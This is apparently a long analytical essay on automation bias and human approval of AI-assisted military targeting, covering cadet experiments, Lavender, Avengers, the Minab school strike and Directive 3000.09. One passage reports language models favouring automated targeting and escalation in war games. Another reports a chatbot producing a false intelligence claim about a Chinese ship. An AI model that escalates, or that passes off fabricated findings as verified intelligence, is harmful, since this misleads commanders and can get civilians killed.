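Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concluded that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is questionable because it is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include nearly every easier trial with AI advice. Participants who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with would then count as having rejected good advice. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes about 1,580 trials, and the researchers counted 1,592. The cadets' numbers match in the same way. The result for wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because it counts only people who changed their answer.

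*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study, gives better evidence that soldiers ignore good advice. In the study, 81 officer cadets watched video clips while playing the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting other soldiers. In each clip a stranger appeared with a rifle or a camera, or with a gun or a phone. The cadets were to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those vision AI produces, some had wrong labels, and some had none.

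The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, but what the stranger was carrying often did. In the clear version of the rifle-and-camera clips, with the stranger in military clothing and a wrong label on the screen, the researchers used their model to estimate a 94% chance of a correct decision for the rifle and only 32% for the camera. This means about two-thirds of the cadets would have shot a person with a camera. The researchers blame the camera's unusual shape. A correct label should prevent this sort of mistake, but the researchers found no sign that correct labels helped.

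In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw rather than on the labels. They add that the result challenges both the hope that AI will make soldiers more humane and the fear that it will make them careless. The experiment has two limitations. First, the briefing told the cadets that labels could be incorrect, a warning unlikely to be as plain in a supplier's manual. Second, only 27 cadets saw the blurred clips, where labels should matter most, and a sample that small could easily miss a real effect. In one comparison using those clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision differed by nearly 18 percentage points between a wrong label and no label, but the difference was not statistically significant.

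The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was widest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage, and more detailed information closed it. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that a single study has clear limits.

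This seriously challenges the common assumption that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a computer gives them. It doesn't settle the matter, because officers could trust an AI less than a human and still trust both too much. If they approved 90% of bad strikes proposed by colleagues and 80% of those proposed by software, they would show algorithm aversion and still approve far too many.

It is also unclear whether the added detail helped participants check the recommendation properly or simply reassured them. The researchers report more thoughtful evaluation, which fits the first interpretation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs against automation bias make people verify the output independently, whereas explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Researchers could settle the question by attaching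 equally detailed explanations to right and wrong recommendations and seeing whether approval rises only for the right ones.

Surveys also find that senior officers' trust in AI is conditional. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, conducted in October 2023. They trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left humans some control and came under international oversight. These are opinions about AI in strategic decisions, which may be a poor guide to how a tired officer handles a queue of targets. Lushenko also notes that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others rely on it, so a new lieutenant in the drone company may learn how much to question the software mainly by watching her captain.

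### Why officers may rely more on AI in the field

Officers seem more independent in these recent experiments than the early automation-bias research would suggest, probably in part because participants could judge the evidence for themselves. A West Point cadet could compare the wings with a guide, and an Australian cadet could see the rifle. Under the fictional rule 31H, the commander may receive a label and a score before anyone has looked at the video, which would make her more like a pilot who has stopped checking the instruments than like those cadets.

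The experiments with aircraft pictures also used advice that was wrong half the time, and no army would knowingly field such a system. If software has been right 97 times out of 100, an officer has good reason to trust it, and that trust will make the three mistakes harder to catch. The Australian and American cadets made at most 12 decisions each, too few for boredom or habit to develop. But a real commander has lawyers and analysts around her, can often wait, and knows that somebody may die. This could make her more careful than the West Point cadets, who were earning bonus points.

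The most serious gap in the experiments is that they mainly tested whether people accept a recommendation they can see. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission. None of the recent experiments with soldiers or cadets described here measured what happens when software hides the second-best target, puts the wrong vehicle at the top of a list, or sends fifty nominations in a day. A finding that officers resist individual recommendations is therefore weak evidence that software doesn't influence them in other ways.

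### Advice from language models

War games have compared the choices of experts with those of language models, because a model's tendencies affect its advice. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Their first task included recommending rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game.

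Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models recommended holding fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose to use the new weapon for automated targeting more often. The models' simulated discussions showed what the researchers call "a farcical harmony", and telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A commander who asked such a model to argue both sides might have received the same opinion from each.

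These models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer ones in simulated nuclear crises and still found marked differences between them. Claude managed escalation much as a sophisticated human might, while GPT tended towards wishful thinking. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier set of games in which the model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. Replacing one model with another may therefore change the slant of the advice a commander receives, even if the interface looks the same.

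None of these games tested whether human players changed their minds after hearing from a model. In the 48-team game, the researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well its crew had been trained. Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on the experts' choices. The game could have missed a moderate effect with so few teams, but the result is still worrying because people who write rules of engagement for an AI weapon should care a great deal about whether it works.

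### A requirement that armed forces could meet

A requirement of "no influence" would rule out useful advice, and it would also be impossible to meet. Even if the commander ignored every recommendation, the software would still have selected which vehicles she saw. Showing her only the "raw" evidence wouldn't remove that influence, because something has to select the few minutes she sees from thousands of hours of video.

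A weaker requirement could have three parts:

- The system may change the commander's decision only by giving her evidence that she, or someone on her staff, can check in the time available.
- It must show what it left out that could have changed the decision, such as another explanation of the same images, a target with less risk to civilians, or a vehicle just below the cut-off.
- The armed force must test officers in realistic conditions with planted errors, and report separately how often they accept right and wrong advice.

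The first part would exclude an unexplained priority score but allow the warning about the clinic. The second resembles Talbert's proposal that doctrine should specify when a system must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. This part can only partly succeed, because no system can list what its sensors never recorded. The third is necessary because an officer who can check the evidence may not do so. Having her record a judgement before she sees the advice would also let testers calculate how much weight she gives it.

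Such a requirement would slow targeting down, and it would be unreasonable for a ship that has only seconds to stop a missile. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be long enough to notice that a symbol is over a friendly airfield, but it is far too short to check whether a farmhouse has become a clinic. For the lorry, the minimum would have to depend on how long that check takes.

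The tests also have no obvious pass mark, because the same score can be good enough in one area and not in another. Suppose officers accepted 95% of right nominations and 8% of wrong ones. Of the 67 alerts on the valley road, they would approve about 17 of the 18 launchers and about four of the 49 harmless vehicles. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed threat, those four strikes do as much harm as missing 36 launchers, which outweighs the benefit of finding 17, and the unit would do better to ignore the software. In the northern zone, where 180 alerts were correct and 40 were false, the same officers would approve 171 launchers and about three harmless vehicles. By the same arithmetic, the software would be well worth using there, although the law would still require the commander to take every feasible precaution to find those three.

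## Human approval of AI-assisted strikes in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Apart from experiments, the public learns how people approve strikes mostly from anonymous officers, leaked inquiries and the companies that make the weapons. Military Times reported that Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the congressional commission in September 2026 that reporters and whistleblowers have often revealed more about military AI than governments have. Officials in Israel, Ukraine and the United States all say that people approve the targets AI finds. The disputes are mainly about what those people look at and how long they take.

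### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli program that marks people as suspected fighters of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, after speaking to six intelligence officers who, Common Dreams reported, had used AI to generate targets during the war. A second program, Habsora, picks out buildings to bomb, according to The Conversation. A third, "Where's Daddy?", alerts the military when someone Lavender has marked returns home, often to his family.

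The officers said that early in the war, the army gave them sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. In a passage summarised by Longreads (2024), one source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

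Checking the target's sex could catch a mistake only when Lavender had marked a woman. The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Suppose it marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 wrong names among 980, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%. The true rate may have been higher, because +972 Magazine says the 10% measures errors by Lavender's own criteria, which the magazine calls lax.

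In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover repeats The Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A 10% error rate would mean Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though nobody outside the military knows how many of them the military attacked.

The army had also decided in advance how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter, and that the army had several times accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. Like the table in Arkin's ethical governor, these limits settle proportionality before anyone knows the facts of a strike. They are even harder to defend when the identification is wrong. If the marked man is not a fighter, a strike can kill him and up to 20 people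 around him for no military gain and still be within the limit. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made the general point to the congressional commission that when commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine operates within a framework that people defined.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2024) summary, the Israeli military replied that the software's output is only advisory and that people still make the key targeting decisions. The military did not deny that Lavender exists. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

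Both sides therefore agree that a person approved the strikes. They disagree about whether that person had to check anything, and a written directive would not settle this, because officers can ignore it. The six anonymous officers are a small group, and outsiders can't tell how typical their units were or how long the practice lasted. But they took part in the work, and their account reflects badly on them, which makes it more credible. The military could answer them with logs showing how long officers spent on each target and how many targets they refused.

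Abraham's account can be reconciled with the experiments by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, in which Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system. Abraham's sources say the army told its officers they could adopt the list, and an officer who distrusts the software can still approve its targets because her superiors expect it. In that case the orders are mainly at fault, and training her to resist automation bias would do little good.

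### Ukraine's operators

Ukraine keeps a person in the loop for most attacks on the ground. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the drone maker Aero Center, says a strike always requires an operator's command, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company interviewed for Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) said it also leaves the final decision to an operator. Matviyuk also has a practical reason to keep the operator, because automatic targeting finds fewer than half of camouflaged targets. He still wants software to do more of the operator's job, and three pressures push Ukraine in the same direction.

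One is the number of targets. Avengers, an AI platform within Ukraine's Delta command system, analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. At that rate, it finds one every 50 seconds. People then validate the targets and decide which ones are worth scarce munitions. The scarcity probably helps, because an army that can't strike everything has to choose. But it may be easing, since an attack drone can cost as little as $400 and Ukraine allocated $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of them.

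Losing operators also leaves less time to review each target. Since 2024 a Russian drone unit called Rubicon has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. If ten operators shared 200 possible targets in an eight-hour shift, they would have 24 minutes for each. If seven were killed or wounded, the remaining three would have about seven minutes for each, and would be working under threat of attack. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants full autonomy. Remote control could improve review, because an operator in Lviv can think more calmly than one in a trench.

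However, a distant operator depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. If the link fails during the last seconds of an attack, the operator can neither see the target nor call off the strike. Terminal guidance software can keep the drone on its chosen target without the link. The operator has still picked the target, much as a pilot does when firing an AMRAAM air-to-air missile, but the approval comes earlier. It also cannot be withdrawn once the link is lost, so nobody could stop the drone if a family walked up to the target.

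Ukraine no longer requires a person to approve each interception by at least one of its systems, the Octopus, which is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The same reasoning applies to a ship's defence against missiles.

The Cipher Brief also warns that exhausted analysts may approve what Avengers finds without properly checking it. That is plausible, but it gives no figure for how many detections they reject. Mysyshyn told the congressional commission that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. This doesn't show that people think less about each strike either, because some of those hours may have been spent passing messages and copying coordinates between systems.

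### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's language model, Claude, built in. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over limits on military use.

According to Military Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Claude ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who receives a finished justification has to find the flaws in an argument that already reads well, instead of starting with the evidence.

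Reports differ on how much of the first day's list the software produced. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports hundreds of strike coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports roughly 1,000 suggested targets. Either figure is compatible with Admiral Cooper's promise that people would make the final decision.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* gives the fullest public description of the approval step. It relies heavily on Bloomberg's interviews with officials familiar with an internal Pentagon inquiry. Proposed targets went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets and match weapons to them), legal advisers and commanders. The US process therefore had far more formal review than the one Abraham's sources described in Gaza. Because diplomatic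 talks had collapsed shortly before the attack, the reviewers had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

### The school in Minab

One of the targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the compound. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the school from the compound was built sometime between 2013 and 2016.

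Reported death tolls from the Minab strike range from 156 to at least 168. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 had died, without calling this a final count. There has been no final accounting, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

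American records still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but it was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

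The UN mission describes the intelligence somewhat differently. It says the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The two accounts are compatible, since planners could have had an old label for the building and a newer report about the commander.

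The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that US forces aimed at the school building and did not hit it by accident while attacking the base, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). It found that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and recklessly went ahead, but it did not conclude that they knew the building was a school. The US State Department rejected the findings, and President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

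#### What part the AI played

No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude decided by itself that the school was a military site. The wrong label came from a record that people had failed to correct. Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that humans were to blame. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, thought the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates it was given. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision.

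But EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg's sources said Maven had recommended the site for attack, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Some military personnel also expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame.

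Palantir may be right about the software and still not have answered the criticism. An analyst who believes that the system checks the age of a record has less reason to check it herself. If the system doesn't check it either, an outdated record could go unnoticed even if every part of Maven worked as its engineers intended. This would be an error of omission, like those in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment.

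Several layers of human review did not help, because everyone seems to have relied on the same record. If five reviewers each had an independent 80% chance of catching a mistake, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If all five start from the same wrong label and have no other evidence, the fifth is hardly more likely to catch it than the first. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the label stayed high as the target moved through the process. Later reviewers may have treated the earlier approvals as extra evidence, as may also have happened with the two Patriot batteries that misidentified the Hornet.

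Other evidence was easy to find. The satellite images showed a playground and sports markings, and the school had its own website. Checking these for a few minutes would have been more useful than rereading the file for an hour.

Two checks might have led someone to examine the site. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it. Central Command also had a team that assessed risks to civilians, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

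The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026. Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the US midterm elections in November. Most of what is known about Maven's part in the strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame the software and others the people who used it.

#### What changed in the software

After the strike, Palantir developed new functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for information that could disqualify it, including inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Keating says the aim is to have the system review its intelligence again before it makes a recommendation.

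This change is sensible and would address the complaint that Maven only assembled the case for a strike. How much it would have helped at Minab depends on which sources the software can access. If it checked only the official database, it would have found the same wrong label again. To catch the error, it would have needed the analyst's 2019 note, a recent satellite image or a public source. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps, which could flag a possible school for a person to examine.

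The new functions could also make the original problem worse. Staff who already expected Maven to catch stale records now have a better reason to expect it, and "no inconsistencies found" beside a target is reassuring. It would be safer for the screen to list the sources the software compared and the date of each. A reviewer who saw that the newest image was seven years old would know to ask for a more recent one.

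### A false report about a Chinese ship

The Minab strike involved old information that people had entered into a database. CNN reported that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship during the Iran war in spring 2026 after an AI system itself produced a false claim about nuclear components.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for an intelligence report, and circulated it. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

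The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers are used to assuming that a report in the standard format was written by a trained person who weighed the sources. Here the format made a chatbot's guess look like such work, and readers seem not to have been told how the analyst reached the conclusion.

Few sources support the details of the near miss. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the original information commented.

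Officials caught the error shortly before the operation, when they looked more closely at the intelligence and learned that the analyst had used a chatbot. The reports do not explain who asked for that closer look or why, and Keating writes that no outsider knows how the error came to light. If it was a routine check before any boarding, the safeguards worked, though alarmingly late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through.

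Either way, human review succeeded in this case, though it probably had advantages that the review at Minab lacked. The officials were considering a single ship, and boarding a Chinese vessel was obviously dangerous enough to justify another look. The school at Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets, and an armed force cannot count on reviewers to be as suspicious of every target on such a list. One of CNN's sources said that the ship was not the only case of a false AI finding in US intelligence.

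US officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Requiring every report to state which parts came from AI would take little effort, and with such a rule the officers planning the boarding would at least have known what to ask the analyst.

### What a thousand strikes in a day can prove

Critics often treat the pace of the Iran campaign as evidence that human approval was a formality. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The division is right, since a day has 86,400 seconds, but it describes one person who approves every target alone and without a break. For a group sharing the work, the formula is

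**time per case = number of approvers × time each one works / number of cases**

Ten people working in parallel around the clock would have 864 seconds, or more than 14 minutes, for each of 1,000 targets. (With eight-hour shifts, keeping ten at work all day would take a staff of thirty.) Other assumptions change the answer a good deal:

| Approvers at work | Period, around the clock | Cases they consider | Time per case |
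|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 24 hours | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 24 hours | 2,000, of which they reject half | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 3 days | 1,000 | 43 minutes |

The last row may be closer to what happened than the first, because US staff assessed the targets over several days before the attack. If one commander still had to approve every target personally within a day, she would have 86 seconds for each, however many analysts had prepared the files. She could reasonably rely on their work, but then the analysts would be making the real judgement, and the public would need to know how they made it.

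So the volume of strikes does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, and it does not show careful review either. The 20 seconds reported from Gaza is stronger evidence, because it comes from people describing how long they actually took. Four facts would go most of the way to settling the question in any of these wars:

- **The number of approvers.** This should count the people who could refuse a target and who examined the evidence for themselves. Someone who only forwards a file adds nothing.
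- **The time they spent on each case.** An average can mislead. If ten approvers averaged 14.4 minutes over 1,000 targets, they might have spent one minute on each of 900 and two and a quarter hours on each of the other 100.
- **The evidence they saw.** It matters whether they had the video or only a label and a score, and how old the evidence was.
- **The rejection rate.** This means little until someone compares it with the software's error rate. If 10% of nominations are wrong and officers reject 2%, then at least 8% of all nominations are wrong ones that they approved. If only 1% are wrong, rejecting 2% may be perfectly adequate.

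Very little of this is public:

| | Lavender in Gaza | Avengers in Ukraine | Maven in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though several kinds of specialist took part |
| Time per case | About 20 seconds, according to officers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evidence they saw | No duty to look at raw intelligence, according to officers; the military says analysts must examine each target | Unknown, though the software works from drone and camera video | For the school, an outdated record |
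| Rejection rate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Armed forces could supply most of these figures without revealing how they find targets. Software that manages a target queue could easily record when an officer opened a file and what she did with it. The law does little to make armed forces publish anything. The Pentagon must report to Congress every year on civilian casualties, but according to Military Times it does not have to state whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed to the congressional commission that the Pentagon be required to do so. The Pentagon may not have the data to comply. Its inspector general found in May 2026 that funding had ended for the platform that managed its civilian harm data.

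## What national policies and supplier contracts require

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the best-known national rule on human judgement in the use of force. It probably did not apply to Maven, the software that put the school in Minab on a target list, because the directive covers weapons and Maven does not fire any. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

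### What the directive's standard demands

The glossary defines "operator" as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, but it doesn't define "appropriate" or "judgment". The vagueness has some use, because one fixed standard would suit some weapons badly. A ship's gun firing at incoming missiles can't wait for someone to think about each one, while a drone hunting lorries near a village perhaps should. But nobody can show from the text alone that a particular amount of judgement is too little.

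The words "allow" and "the use of force" matter as much. The requirement that the design "allow" judgement applies to the equipment, so a commander with a well-designed weapon could still approve every target in 20 seconds. "The use of force" is broader than the choice of each target, so a commander who sends a drone to attack launchers in one valley for two hours has arguably exercised judgement over it, even if she never sees the lorry the drone hits.

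The requirements around that sentence are more concrete:

- Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
- The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input.
- The controls must make clear to a trained operator what he has to do and what the system will do, report the system's status, and let him switch functions on and off.
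- The military services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgement and to follow the law and the ROE.

So the operator has to know a good deal about the weapon but not necessarily much about the target. The directive requires data sources and technologies that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people could be engineers far from the battle. It doesn't require the operator to know why the system selected a particular target.

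The directive also requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and reasonably adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. But an acceptable level is a threshold, like those in the valley-road calculations, that somebody has to choose. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not state any.

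### Which weapons need senior review

Whether a weapon needs approval from senior officials depends mainly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A weapon ordered to attack "any rocket launcher" is therefore autonomous, because it selects the target itself.

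Applied to the fictional drone company and its brigade, the categories would probably work out like this:

| System | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on the lorry the commander chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| A drone that searches the northern zone and attacks any launcher it finds | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A gun that shoots down drones attacking the brigade's headquarters while a soldier supervises it | Autonomous weapon for local defence | No |
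| The same gun, set to fire at people who approach the fence | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A jammer that selects and disables enemy radios by itself | Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Software that puts lorries in the commander's target queue | Probably not a weapon system | No, because the directive does not apply |

The exemption for local defence probably covers Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. It applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but an aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with people inside. The directive therefore requires no extra scrutiny of these weapons for the kind of mistake that killed the Tornado's crew. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions or unarmed platforms.

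A weapon that does need review must be approved twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from all three of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Each time, the officials check that the design allows human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the legal review, the tests and, before fielding, the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

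This partly addresses the worry that new ROE could switch on a weapon's automatic mode. A weapon with both automatic and semi-automatic modes needs the review, and commanders may not use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. Headquarters therefore cannot properly activate a mode that nobody has reviewed. But a weapon able to select its own targets may still count as semi-autonomous if no mode is "intended" to work that way, so its category depends partly on what its developers say they intend. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap and favours updating the definitions.

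The directive also requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Retraining a classifier for use in a desert would probably require one. Many small software updates might together change a weapon substantially without any one of them triggering a review, although the directive does require testing after changes.

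The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Only the officials who would carry out the review, the vice chairman and the three under secretaries, may ask for a waiver. A waiver removes the two approvals and their checklists, but the design standard, the testing requirements and the separate legal review still apply. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require anyone to announce it.

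Outsiders can't tell how often any of this happens. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the department would not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*).

The directive cannot require a person to approve each attack, since it explains how to approve weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. The Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop" either. Lawfare says many people inside and outside the Defense Department wrongly believe the directive bans certain kinds of weapon, when it only determines which ones need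 extra scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) reads the directive in much the same way and for that reason calls it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its own process

For AI, the directive relies on the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished as of April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

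The GAO also questioned ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects. Some were at an early stage, and the ten included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, so the answers don't show that anyone fielded an autonomous weapon improperly. But they suggest that the monitoring the directive requires before fielding may be hard to arrange.

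### A new doctrine and an overdue update

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further than the directive in describing where the armed forces are heading. Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished text, reports that a new chapter on the future contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the latter, the person would be on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

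These passages predict and recommend but do not authorise any weapon. "Initiates actions" could mean anything from turning a camera to firing a missile. The description of current practice is also too simple, because Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output and says that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but supplies none. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

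On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of defense (whom it calls the secretary of war) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and that their systems "respect the chain of command".

Respecting the chain of command is a different requirement from exercising judgement. A drone that attacks only in the valley where an authorised officer sent it respects the chain of command, whether or not anyone looks at its targets. The memorandum uses the phrase "human oversight" once, in a complaint that competitors show little regard for it. It does require AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop could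 meet that definition.

The deadline fell on 3 September. No updated directive seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. In November, *'A moral red line'?* by Rabechault and Zamora still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American standard. The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a text appears, nobody outside the Pentagon can know whether any update keeps the two senior reviews, shortens them or drops the word "judgment".

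### The Senate committee's list

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it content by listing what a system must have:

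- supervision by human operators
- a method of intervening in an attack or ending it
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
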